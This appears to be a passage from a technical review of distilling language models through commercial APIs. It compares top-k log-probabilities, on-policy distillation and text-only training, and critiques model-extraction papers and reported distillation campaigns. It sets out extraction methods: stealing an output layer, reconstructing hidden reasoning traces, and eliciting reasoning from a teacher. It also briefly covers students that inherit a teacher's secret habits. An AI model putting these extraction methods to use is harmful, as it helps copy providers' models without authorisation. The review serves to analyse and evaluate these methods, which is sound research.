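The students' figures come from the best of many checkpoints for each habit, which raises them somewhat, but the researchers found the same pattern without selecting checkpoints this way. A student distilled from a teacher with no secret habit rarely produced false confessions to 12 of the 14 habits. For the other two, it produced them in 16.5% of answers to the most direct prompt, because its answers often described a made-up goal.

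Students trained on the top-20 lists confessed more often than students trained only on the text, especially to habits that rarely appeared in the replies, so the lists evidently carried information that the text did not. However, the student had to be closely related to the teacher. When the student was the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average confession rate under the most direct prompt was 18%, below the teachers' 22%. Prasanna and colleagues used the top 20 to save memory. Their results show that a list of this size can carry a complex trait, but they did not test whether the full distribution would carry more or less.

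### Results at the sizes an API returns

Anshumann and colleagues provide the most direct measurements at k of 1, 5, 10 and 20. They used the small student from the first table but gave the probability outside the top k at each position to the token that came next in the real text. The second column shows how much of full distillation's improvement in loss on real text each top-k list achieved.

| Training target | Share of the improvement | Calibration error | Benchmarks |
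|---|---|---|---|
| Real next token, no teacher | 0% | 1.2% | 40.4 |
| Top 1 | −5% | 7.1% | 41.3 |
| Top 5 | 44% | 4.4% | 42.4 |
| Top 10 | 61% | 3.3% | 42.4 |
| Top 20 | 73% | 2.3% | 42.9 |
| Top 100 | 97% | 1.2% | 43.0 |
| Full distribution | 100% | 0.7% | 42.1 |

Increasing k from 5 to 20, as OpenAI did in 2024, would have raised the student's share of the improvement from 44% to 73%. The top-20 student still had about three times the calibration error of the full-distribution student, but its benchmark score was no worse.

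A customer who trains on the teacher's replies could use the same method by giving the leftover probability to the token the teacher wrote, but this still gives the tail too little weight. If the tail mass is 10%, the written token lies in the tail about one time in ten and then receives a probability of 10%, so the tail's average target is only 1%. The corrected bucket loss from the previous section avoids this error, so it might do better than 73%.

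Other experiments at these sizes show that the results depend heavily on the loss. When Khanbayov and Kurban used a rescaled loss and no ordinary training, the student's final tail mass differed from the teacher's by 33 percentage points with ten tokens and by 28 points with 16.

Yang and colleagues found that the student's score depended much less on k with ResOPD. After one pass through the training problems, the student averaged 44.5% across three sets of competition problems with k = 1 or 4, 45.1% with k = 16 and 46.8% with k = 32. But an API customer could not use ResOPD in full, because the top-k list lacks the teacher's probabilities for tail tokens.

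Evidence is missing on how a bucket loss at k = 20 compares with the full distribution for the same teacher and student, which is the case that matters most to an API customer. Anshumann and colleagues tested the bucket with 50 tokens. Prasanna and colleagues used it with 20 but did not train a student on the full distribution. In the comparisons that did include such a student, all the teachers had fewer than 13 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 10 billion. These comparisons also provide little evidence about long written answers or programming, where a rare token can change the rest of the output.

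## Scoring text of the student's choosing

The researchers who measured these losses had the teacher's weights, so they could run any text through it. An API customer usually gets log-probabilities only for text the teacher writes. OpenAI's chat API, for example, returns them for the tokens in the visible part of the model's reply, and its reference page lists no setting that returns them for text the customer supplies. This restriction rules out the usual form of on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores text written by the student.

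### One pass over any text

A transformer can process a 1,000-token text in one pass, which gives a hidden vector and a next-token distribution at every position. Each distribution depends only on the tokens before it, so the calculation is the same no matter who wrote the text. Generating text takes longer, because the model must choose each token before it can compute the next distribution. Someone with the weights can therefore score a student's answer, or a page from a web corpus, much faster than the model could generate a text of the same length.

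Software for running open models normally lets users score text of their choosing. *OpenAI-Compatible API with Logprobs*, a guide from the AI chip maker FuriosaAI, shows how to request log-probabilities for the generated tokens, as in OpenAI's API. It also shows how to request them for every token of the prompt, using an extension from the vLLM program. Many standard benchmarks need the prompt values because they compare the probabilities a model gives to several ready-made answers. According to NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities*, a chat API will not work for such tests.

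### How on-policy distillation works

A student that trains only on the teacher's writing never practises continuing from its own mistakes. In use, it sooner or later writes something the teacher would not have written, and the rest of its answer then follows a text unlike those it trained on. Researchers call this problem exposure bias. On-policy distillation reduces it by training on the student's own text:

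1. The student receives a question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher processes the question and the answer in one pass, without writing anything.
3. At each position, the training program compares the teacher's probabilities with the student's.
4. The program adjusts the student's weights, and the student answers new questions.

The simplest version uses only the token that the student wrote. With p for the teacher, q for the student and y_t for the token at position t, the program computes

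A_t = log p(y_t) − log q(y_t)

and minimises −Σ A_t log q(y_t), treating each A_t as a fixed number. This raises the probability of tokens that the teacher finds more likely than the student does, and lowers the probability of the others.

Suppose the student is asked what 14 pens cost at 3 dollars each and writes "14 × 3 = 32, so the total is 32". The table gives invented probabilities for six of the tokens.

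| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | A_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| × | 0.85 | 0.90 | +0.06 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.99 | +0.01 |
| = | 0.97 | 0.98 | +0.01 |
| 32 (first) | 0.40 | 0.002 | −5.30 |
| 32 (second) | 0.95 | 0.80 | −0.17 |

Nearly all the correction falls on the first "32", where the student made its mistake. The second "32" is also wrong, but it follows from what the student has already written, so the teacher gives it a high probability. The score for the first "32" shows that the token is bad but not what should replace it. If the program also has the teacher's most likely tokens at that position, it can raise the student's probability of "42" directly.

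According to Yang and colleagues, practical training systems send both the top-k list and the probability of the student's token. Even if OpenAI's API accepted student text, it would often omit that token's probability when the student made a serious mistake, because the mistaken token tends to fall outside the top 20.

The teacher's scores can help the student even when the teacher cannot solve the problem. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) compared training on 7,000 mathematics problems that the teachers had solved with training on 7,000 that they had failed. A teacher trained beyond the student's recipe improved the student about equally with both sets, while a teacher with the same recipe as the student hardly helped with either. A customer who collects only correct answers from an API would therefore miss part of what a teacher with extra training can pass on.

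### Student text compared with teacher text

Scoring student text is useful to the extent that it works better than training on the teacher's replies, which an API already supplies with log-probabilities. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) compares the two by changing only the source of the training text. The paper distills Llama-3.1-8B into Llama-3.2-1B on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, using the full distribution at every position. The best average accuracy was 72% with student text and 73% with teacher text.

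The direction of the KL divergence made a larger difference. With KL(p ‖ q), accuracy was between 71% and 73% for both sources of text and both learning rates. With the reverse divergence, KL(q ‖ p), it ranged from 35% to 72%. The reverse divergence gives almost no correction for a token with very low probability under the student, even if its probability under the teacher is high, and teacher text often contains such tokens.

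Training on student text did help with harder problems. In the arithmetic task, Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. On problems with four numbers instead of the three used in training, students trained on their own text had 10–15% higher accuracy with either divergence. This advantage did not reliably persist after a later round of reinforcement learning. Student text also gave the best result in a test with longer mathematical solutions, averaging 622 tokens, but Piskorz and colleagues ran each setting of that test only once. None of their students had more than 1.5 billion parameters.

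The source of the text can also affect which habits the student picks up. When the teacher was instructed to reason in Spanish, nearly all the students began answering in Spanish, but those trained on their own English text with the reverse divergence mostly kept to English. Customers might therefore prefer teacher text if they want a faithful copy, but not if they want only the teacher's skill.

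Two other comparisons favour student text more clearly. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) trained a student that handles images and text, starting from an average benchmark score of 67.6. After 50 updates with the same questions, teachers and loss, the student scored 68.6 with teacher text and 69.8 with its own. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also found that student text worked better for both pairs of models on which it compared the two sources. But both papers used the reverse divergence, which Piskorz and colleagues found to work poorly on teacher text. An API customer who trains on the teacher's replies can use KL(p ‖ q) instead, so these results probably overstate the disadvantage of teacher text for that customer.

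Zhao and colleagues also found that the student can learn from text it wrote before training began. In their method, the student answers each question once, the teacher scores those answers once, and training reuses the stored scores. This method beat continual on-policy distillation for 14 of 17 pairs of models. The table shows average scores on four sets of competition mathematics problems, with Qwen3-1.7B as the student and Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the teacher.

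| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 9.0% |
| Student after continual on-policy distillation | 26.2% |
| Student trained on its own answers, scored once | 39.8% |
| Teacher | 47.5% |

Answer length explains part of the difference, because the continual run allowed answers of up to 16,000 tokens, compared with about 4,000 for the stored answers. With the same limit for both, the stored answers still led by 9.5 points at the end of training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a student very different from its teacher drifts during continual training into long, repetitive text, where the teacher's scores are less useful. Continual training did better for some closely matched pairs and when the student was a base model too weak to write useful first answers.

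This makes the task smaller for anyone with limited access, because the teacher scores one fixed set of student answers instead of answering requests throughout the training run.

### From one pass to a thousand calls

The echo setting in OpenAI's older completions API would have made this easy. If the prompt included the student's answer, a single call returned all the values p(y_t) needed for the simplest form of on-policy distillation. OpenAI blocked this use of echo for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct but left it available for two older base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 28 September 2026 as the scheduled shutdown date for all three models.

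Without echo, a customer needs an API that accepts the beginning of the teacher's answer, and each call scores one position. In the example, the customer would send the question with "14 × 3 =" as the start of the answer and ask for one more token. The reply would include the top 20 log-probabilities at the position where the student went wrong. The next call would add the student's "32", regardless of which token the teacher chose, and ask for the token after it.

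The counts below assume a 100-token question and a 1,000-token answer. The last row uses the stored-basis shortcut, which also requires an API whose log-probabilities reflect logit bias.

| Access | Calls | Tokens processed | Values per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | One pass | 1,100 | Whole vocabulary |
| API with echo | 1 | 1,100 | Student's token and a few others |
| API that continues a partial answer | 1,000 | 599,500 | Top 20 |
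| The same, with full distributions recovered | 1 million | 600 million | Whole vocabulary |

The number of tokens processed is high because every call repeats the question and all of the answer so far. The total grows roughly with the square of the answer's length, so an answer of 10,000 tokens would take 51 million. Zhao and colleagues trained on 14,116 questions with one answer each. If those answers averaged 1,000 tokens, collecting top-20 lists for them would take 14 million calls. At $0.50 per million tokens, the calls would cost about $4,200, or less with a discount for repeated text. A company could afford that, though scoring the same answers with the weights would process 545 times fewer tokens.

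A caller could also score only some of the positions. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Huanxin Sheng and others in which using 1% of the tokens recovered much of the benefit of on-policy distillation. A 1,000-token answer would then need ten calls, if the caller could pick the right positions without scoring the others. Cutting answers short works less well. When Zhao and colleagues trained on only the first quarter of each answer, with the same total number of tokens, the student learned more slowly and ended with lower accuracy.

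OpenAI's chat API does not offer this route, as its reference page describes no way to continue an unfinished reply. The Predicted Outputs setting accepts a draft of the expected reply, but the model still writes its own text, and the API reports only how many of the draft's tokens appeared in that text. A customer could paste the student's answer into a question and ask the model to repeat it, but the log-probabilities would measure how well the model copies. The model would give "32" a high probability because "32" is in the question.

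*EvoOPD* (2026) points out that a teacher behind a text-only API can still read a student's answer and write a diagnosis or a correction. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) counts distillation from this kind of feedback as on-policy if the answers come from the current student.

The teacher can also take over partway through the student's text. *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains on teacher responses that continue from what the student wrote, so the student learns from a complete correction instead of separate corrections to single tokens. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, this raised the success rate by 13.4 points over ordinary on-policy distillation. With an API that continues partial answers, one call could return the teacher's continuation with a top-20 list at every position. The lists would cover only that continuation, leaving the student's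 tokens unscored.

### Hidden reasoning and hidden vectors

Even the teacher's own text is incomplete when the teacher is a reasoning model. OpenAI's API bills for hidden reasoning tokens but leaves them out of the reply, so a customer gets neither their text nor their log-probabilities. These tokens can be most of the output, since the final answer may take only a few lines. Someone who has a reasoning model's weights can read and score everything it generates.

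A student that learns only from the visible answer may copy the teacher's near-certainty without learning the calculation behind it. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) tries to supply the missing steps by asking the teacher for a brief solution and then for expansions of it. A student can learn from the resulting explanation, but that explanation may not match the teacher's hidden reasoning.

The weights also give access to the hidden vectors, which can store exact distributions compactly. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the company DeepSeek used these vectors to combine more than ten specialised teachers into one student. The student wrote the training text, and the teachers scored it over the whole vocabulary. DeepSeek rejected the method of scoring only the token the student chose, which needs fewer resources, because its noisy updates often make training unstable.

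To save space, DeepSeek stored each teacher's last hidden vector at every position instead of the logits, and rebuilt the exact distributions during training. It grouped the training examples by teacher so it loaded each teacher's output layer only once per batch.

Khanbayov and Kurban tested such a cache with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. At each of 200 training steps, the loss computed from stored vectors equalled the loss computed from the running teacher. The same cache can be used to train several students, with any choice of loss. An API customer who had stolen the output layer would still lack the vectors.

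Some methods use vectors from deeper in the network. *OPRD* (2026) trains a student to match its teacher's hidden vectors at all 28 layers, on text the student wrote. The teacher and student have the same architecture and output layer, so their vectors are directly comparable. No log-probability API provides these vectors at any value of k.

### When the tokens do not match

A teacher and student that split text differently are hard to compare token by token, even with access to the teacher's weights. Piskorz and colleagues chose both models from the same family for this reason, and the models in *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* use the same vocabulary and token IDs. When a company trains an open student to copy a closed model, the two models will often have different vocabularies.

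Suppose the teacher has a single token for "42", while the student writes "4" and "2" separately. The teacher gives "42" a probability of 0.98 and "44" a probability of 0.005, and no other token that begins with "4" has a noticeable probability. The teacher's probability for the student's first token is the sum, 0.985. For the second token, it is the share of that sum that continues with "2", or 0.98 / 0.985 = 0.995. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) is named after this kind of sum over all tokens that begin with the same bytes.

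Someone with the weights can compute the sum exactly. A customer with a top-20 list can add up only the probabilities of the listed tokens that begin with "4", and any others are in the tail. The true sum lies between the listed total and that total plus the tail mass. This range is narrow where the teacher puts nearly all its probability on one token but can be wide elsewhere. OpenAI's API returns the bytes of each listed token, which helps with the matching.

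Continuing a partial answer can also make the teacher's next prediction unusual. If the caller cuts the text after the student's "4", the teacher has to continue from a lone "4" that it would rarely have generated. The caller can avoid this by cutting only where both models have a token boundary, but then some of the student's positions have no direct score.

*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists training software that supports students and teachers with different vocabularies, so the mismatch can be handled in practice, though it adds a source of error.

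### What chosen queries can learn in theory

The ability to choose the text also matters in learning theory. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) studied a large table of a model's outputs. Each row corresponds to a history h, which is the beginning of a text. Each column pairs a future f, which is a continuation, with a possible next token z. The entry is the log-probability of z after h and f, minus the average log-probability over all tokens at that position.

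If this matrix had rank d, every row would be a weighted combination of d others. The stored-basis shortcut uses the same property for the next token, where it follows from the shape of the output layer. Golowich and his colleagues found that the property also holds approximately for longer continuations in a range of open models, and the output layer does not explain this. They could also generate sensible replies to one prompt by combining a model's outputs on unrelated, nonsensical prompts.

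A low logit rank alone does not make a model easy to learn. For example, a model with a logit rank of only 2 can write 100 random bits and then one more. The last bit shows whether a secret subset of the first 100 contains an odd number of ones, except that the model flips it 10% of the time. Finding the subset is called the noisy parity problem, and researchers widely believe that no efficient method can solve it from samples alone.

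The problem is easy when the caller can choose the queries. The caller sends 100 zeros and sees that the last bit is a 1 with a probability of 10%. If the caller then changes one zero to a one, and that position belongs to the secret subset, the probability rises to 90%. Testing every position takes 101 queries in total. In this example the choice of text matters more than the log-probabilities, because a caller who saw only sampled bits could reach the same answer by repeating each query several times.

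*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), by the same researchers, proves that an algorithm can closely copy a model's distribution over whole texts if the model's logit matrices are close enough to low rank. The algorithm may send any sequence of tokens and receives the logits of the whole vocabulary for the next position. Its running time and number of queries grow only polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary size and the length of the text. A simplified version, run on a very small story-writing model, produced a copy that continued "Once upon a time" with "there was a big house, where a family lived in the house".

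Real models do not meet the theorem's condition that the error of the best rank-d approximation shrink like 1/d^C for a sufficiently large constant C. In OLMo2-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, the error shrank like 1/d^0.1 for ranks between 5 and 500. At that rate, raising the rank a hundredfold reduces the error by only 37%. The proof therefore supports the view that chosen queries are powerful, but it does not guarantee an efficient copy of a real language model.

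The theorem also assumes access that is closer to holding the weights than to using a current API. Golowich and colleagues say that many APIs support queries that return the next-token logits for any sequence, but commercial chat APIs return at most a top-20 list. The 20 tokens differ from one text to the next, so a table built from these lists would have gaps in different places in every row, and the theorem does not cover that case.

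## Student models built from API outputs

People who build a student from a commercial API have mostly trained it on the teacher's text. *SODA* (2026) calls fine-tuning on the teacher's replies the dominant method and says that, in practice, only text is available from models such as GPT-5 and Claude. Some researchers have also tried to use the numbers an API returns. *Clone What You Can't Steal* (Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues, 2025) combines a stolen output layer with distillation to produce a complete working model.

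### A clone with a stolen output layer

The target was distilGPT-2, a public model with six layers and 81 million parameters, which the researchers treated as if it were available only through an API. They collected logits for fewer than 10,000 prompts and used Carlini and colleagues' method to compute a copy of the output layer from them. They then froze this copy inside a new model and trained only the transformer layers, trying versions with four to eight of them. They trained on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The loss was the KL divergence from distilGPT-2's predictions plus the ordinary next-token loss with a weight of 0.1.

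| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | KL divergence from the teacher | Similarity of hidden vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (6 layers) | 81.0 million | 1,826 | 0 | 100% |
| 4-layer student | 67.0 million | 2,013 | 19.26 | 97.3% |
| 5-layer student | 74.1 million | 1,982 | 17.32 | 97.4% |
| 6-layer student | 81.2 million | 1,959 | 15.66 | 97.6% |
| 7-layer student | 88.3 million | 1,922 | 14.37 | 97.5% |
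| 8-layer student | 95.4 million | 1,940 | 13.92 | 97.6% |

Gharami and colleagues highlight their six-layer student, whose hidden vectors are 97.6% similar to the teacher's and whose perplexity is only 7.31% higher. They conclude that an attacker with a small budget can make a high-fidelity replica of a "production-grade" model.

The attack assumes much more access than an API gives. It needs at least d + 1 exact logits per position, where d is the model's width. For distilGPT-2, which has a width of 768, that is 769 logits, about 38 times the 20 values OpenAI returns. The training loss needs even more, since its softmax runs over the teacher's whole vocabulary. Gharami and colleagues defend the assumption by citing Carlini and colleagues, who extracted logits from commercial APIs, but OpenAI blocked that method in 2024. Gharami and colleagues leave APIs that return only top-k probabilities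 to future work.

The teacher's own perplexity of 1,826 is a bigger problem. It means that the teacher's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as an even choice among 1,826 tokens. A model that predicted tokens only from how common they are would probably do about as well, so coming within 7% of this teacher is easy. The students in Khanbayov and Kurban's experiments had perplexities between 11 and 19, though they were larger and used different text. DistilGPT-2 normally predicts text far better than a perplexity of 1,826 suggests, so something probably went wrong in the evaluation.

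The KL divergence is also far too high for a faithful copy. If a student gave every token in distilGPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 the same probability, its divergence from any teacher could not exceed ln 50,257, or 10.8 nats. All five students are above that, so by this measure they imitate the teacher worse than a model that has learned nothing. (The published figures may be sums over several positions, or include the scaling factor from the training loss, in which case they are not comparable with other papers' figures.)

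The two results are also hard to reconcile. The six-layer student's extra loss was 0.07 nats, but its KL divergence from the teacher was 15.66. These would be equal if the teacher's probabilities matched the real text on which the loss was measured.

The similarity of the hidden vectors hardly varies, at 97.3% for the four-layer student and 97.6% for the eight-layer one, although their KL divergences differ by more than 5. Hidden vectors in GPT-2 models tend to share a large common component, so even vectors for unrelated texts can look very similar, and Gharami and colleagues don't report a baseline for unrelated texts. The stolen layer is also in the attacker's coordinates, so the student's hidden vectors need not line up with the teacher's, and the paper describes no step that aligns them.

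Even with sound measurements, the experiment could not show how much the stolen layer helped. It would need a second student trained on the same logits but with an ordinary output layer of its own, and ideally a third trained only on the teacher's text. The choice of teacher also favours the method. Each transformer layer in the table adds about 7.1 million parameters, so six account for 42.5 million. Almost all of the remaining 38.5 million, nearly half the model, are in the output layer that the attack copies. In Llama 3 70B, the output layer is 1.5% of the model. A student narrower than its teacher could not use the stolen layer without an adapter, because the layer expects a hidden vector of the teacher's length.

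The experiment shows that someone with complete logits can freeze a recovered output layer and train a network under it. It offers no evidence that this procedure produces a good copy of a commercial model from a list of 20 log-probabilities.

### Students trained on text alone

Text-only attempts have used commercial teachers. In *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on replies from GPT-3.5-turbo. In their method, LoRD, the student writes two answers to each question. After a training step, LoRD treats whichever answer has become more likely as the better one and trains the student to prefer it to the other. Another loss term keeps the student close to the teacher's reply. If the better answer is still too unlikely, the teacher's reply replaces it.

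With only 16 queries, the student's score for translating German into English rose from 0.130 to 0.308 on BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.377. Plain fine-tuning on the same 16 replies reached 0.302, so the new method added little in this case. Sixteen sentences are too few to teach a model German, so the replies must mainly have shown the student what kind of output to produce. Liang and colleagues found that additional queries helped only slightly, and that the student needs some prior knowledge of the languages involved.

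A student can score close to its teacher without matching the teacher's distribution. Liang and colleagues compared how the plain fine-tuned student and GPT-3.5-turbo ranked candidate tokens, and found a rank correlation of 0.78 on the training examples but 0.27 on new ones.

Reasoning models pose a different difficulty, because the API hides most of what the teacher writes. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, worked around this with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher:

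1. They collected questions, full reasoning and answers from an open reasoning model, and had another model summarise the reasoning in the style of OpenAI's summaries.
2. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write out the full reasoning when given the question, summary and answer.
3. They sent 10,000 questions to GPT-5.4 mini and used this model to expand its summaries and answers into detailed reasoning.
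4. They trained the students on the invented reasoning followed by GPT-5.4 mini's answers.

The students were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The open reasoning model was either DeepSeek-R1 or a weak 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from it. JEEBench contains problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics.

| Training data | MATH-500, Qwen | MATH-500, Llama | JEEBench, Qwen | JEEBench, Llama |
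|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 42.1% | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 13.0% | 27.6% | 6.3% |
| Its answers and summaries | 19.8% | 16.4% | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| Reasoning invented with the weak model's help | 73.2% | 48.3% | 31.6% | 16.8% |
| Reasoning invented with R1's help | 76.0% | 52.4% | 43.7% | 19.9% |
| R1's own reasoning, without GPT-5.4 mini | 72.2% | 59.6% | 43.7% | 23.8% |

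Training on what the API returned made both students worse. Training on the invented reasoning made them better, and with 15,000 queries the Qwen student reached 80.8% on MATH-500. But in the last row, R1's own reasoning, which anyone can generate, did about as well as the reconstruction that used both R1 and GPT-5.4 mini. Zhang and colleagues note that R1 is roughly as strong as GPT-5.4 mini, and they expect the method to help most when the hidden teacher is much stronger than any open model. The nearest test of that case is the row for the weak model, where the Qwen student gained 2.0 points on MATH-500 and 3.3 on JEEBench over no training, but lost 3.3 points on a programming test.

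Zhang and colleagues also used R1 as the hidden teacher, which let them compare invented reasoning with R1's actual reasoning. On JEEBench, the Qwen student scored 43.7% when trained on R1's actual reasoning and 21.6% when trained on its answers alone. With reasoning invented with the weak model's help, the student scored 36.3% if R1's summaries were available and 29.7% if they were not. Hiding the reasoning therefore lowered this student's score by 22.1 points, and reconstruction with the weak model recovered at most about two-thirds of that loss. Log-probabilities for the visible answer would not have filled that gap, because they don't cover the steps that the API leaves out.

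Students can also learn from their own outputs when the teacher returns only text. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5-Chat to teach Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They trained a second model, the discriminator, to tell the teacher's replies from the student's, and rewarded the student for replies that the discriminator classified as the teacher's. They kept training the discriminator as the student improved, so it could supply feedback on the student's latest mistakes. They report that this method consistently beat plain fine-tuning on the teacher's replies, and that the student became comparable to GPT-5-Chat.

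The claim of parity rests on GPT-4o's scores for the replies. A student trained to sound like its teacher should do well on such a test, and ordinary chat seldom requires the knowledge or long reasoning in which a 14-billion-parameter model would fall behind. The result is therefore good evidence that training on text can transfer a teacher's style, but weaker evidence that it can transfer all of its abilities.

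Training on a stronger model's text alone does not reliably improve a student. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained 24 students, one for each combination of four small base models, three open teachers and two sets of prompts. Five of the students did not improve on their base models. Jiang fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 unaltered replies from Qwen3-14B, and the student scored 67.8% on MATH-500. Zhang and colleagues measured 71.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without further training. The test procedures may have differed, but Jiang's score gives no evidence of a gain.

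One reason may be style. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on models that operate websites, points out that a teacher's text mixes its decisions with its phrasing and tone. A small student has to learn both at once, even if only the decisions are useful, and a much larger model's phrasing is often improbable under the student's distribution.

### Text compared with log-probabilities

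Liang and colleagues also trained a student on the probabilities that GPT-3.5-turbo's API returned for at most five candidate tokens per position, which allows a rare direct comparison of text and log-probabilities from a commercial teacher. The table gives accuracy after 64 queries per test on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

| Model | PIQA | TruthfulQA |
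|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B before training | 62.2% | 39.1% |
| Trained on text | 76.0% | 38.1% |
| Trained on returned probabilities | 75.9% | 46.3% |
| Trained on text with LoRD | 78.5% | 40.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.8% | 41.4% |

The teacher's probabilities made no difference on PIQA. Each question has two options, and when the teacher assigns nearly all the probability to one of them, the probabilities of four unlikely alternative tokens add little information.

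The probabilities seem to help on TruthfulQA, but the result is suspect because the student trained on them scored higher than its teacher. In every row of the published results, precision is exactly 0.500 and recall is half the accuracy. This pattern arises when all the correct answers have the same label, such as "A". A model could then raise its score by picking that label more often, so the 46.3% may have little to do with truthfulness. With 64 queries, neither test is much evidence about a student trained on millions of replies.

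Other comparisons cover parts of the question. Prasanna and colleagues found that students trained on top-20 lists revealed hidden habits more often than students trained on the text alone. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, sampled tokens worked about as well as full distributions. Anshumann and colleagues compared top-k lists with full distributions, but their student without a teacher trained on real web text rather than text the teacher had written.

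None of these studies trained the same student separately on text, top-k log-probabilities and full logits from a frontier model. Outsiders cannot run that experiment on a current closed model because only the provider can supply the full distribution. The experiment would be simple with a large open-weight teacher. Researchers would generate one set of replies, store the teacher's full distribution at each position, and train each copy of the student on the same text with no log-probabilities, the top k, or the full distribution.

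### What reported campaigns collected

The largest known attempts to build student models through APIs are ones that AI companies have reported as abuse. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. That is about 1,600 times the 10,000 queries in Zhang and colleagues' main experiment. OpenAI and Google also reported attacks that month, according to Lawfare, and Google described one with 100,000 queries to Gemini.

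The exchanges with Claude almost certainly contained no log-probabilities, because Anthropic's API did not offer them as of 2025. Anthropic describes distillation as training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers further cases of distillation. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of press coverage, Alibaba ran one campaign of 151 million text exchanges aimed at Claude's chain-of-thought reasoning. ClawBeat also lists less direct ways of collecting text, such as buying users' transcripts from resellers and passing conversations between the companies' own models and their users to Claude.

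The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body for developers of advanced models, draws the same line between the two kinds of access. A company that distills its own model may train the student on the teacher's internal probabilities or hidden vectors, while an unauthorised user often has only the outputs. The brief lists five common methods for such users:

- getting the model to write out its reasoning
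- asking it to criticise and improve reasoning that the user supplies
- asking it to grade answers and explain its grading in full
- training a discriminator to tell teacher from student, as Chi and colleagues did
- collecting ordinary replies as training data

None of them needs log-probabilities.

The US government gives a similar but broader account in a joint advisory published in September 2026. In it, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The executive summary describes extracting chain-of-thought reasoning as an advanced tactic and does not mention log-probabilities. According to the advisory, the skills DeepSeek copied include legal work, question answering, creative writing and acting as an agent.

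China's commerce ministry rejects the US accusations as baseless in fact and in law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Its lists are therefore an unreliable guide to exactly which models each company distilled.

Log-probabilities from some of the other teachers could still have been used in training. GPT-4o, which the advisory lists as a teacher for both DeepSeek and Moonshot, returns them, as did some Google and xAI models in 2025. A company already collecting replies from these models could have requested log-probabilities too. But the reported campaigns were mostly aimed at reasoning and agentic skills in the newest models, which tend not to return log-probabilities, and the top-k lists would have needed converting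 for a student with a different vocabulary.

The advisory's list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. It is the only model on that list whose full distribution Moonshot could have read at every position of any text without using an API.
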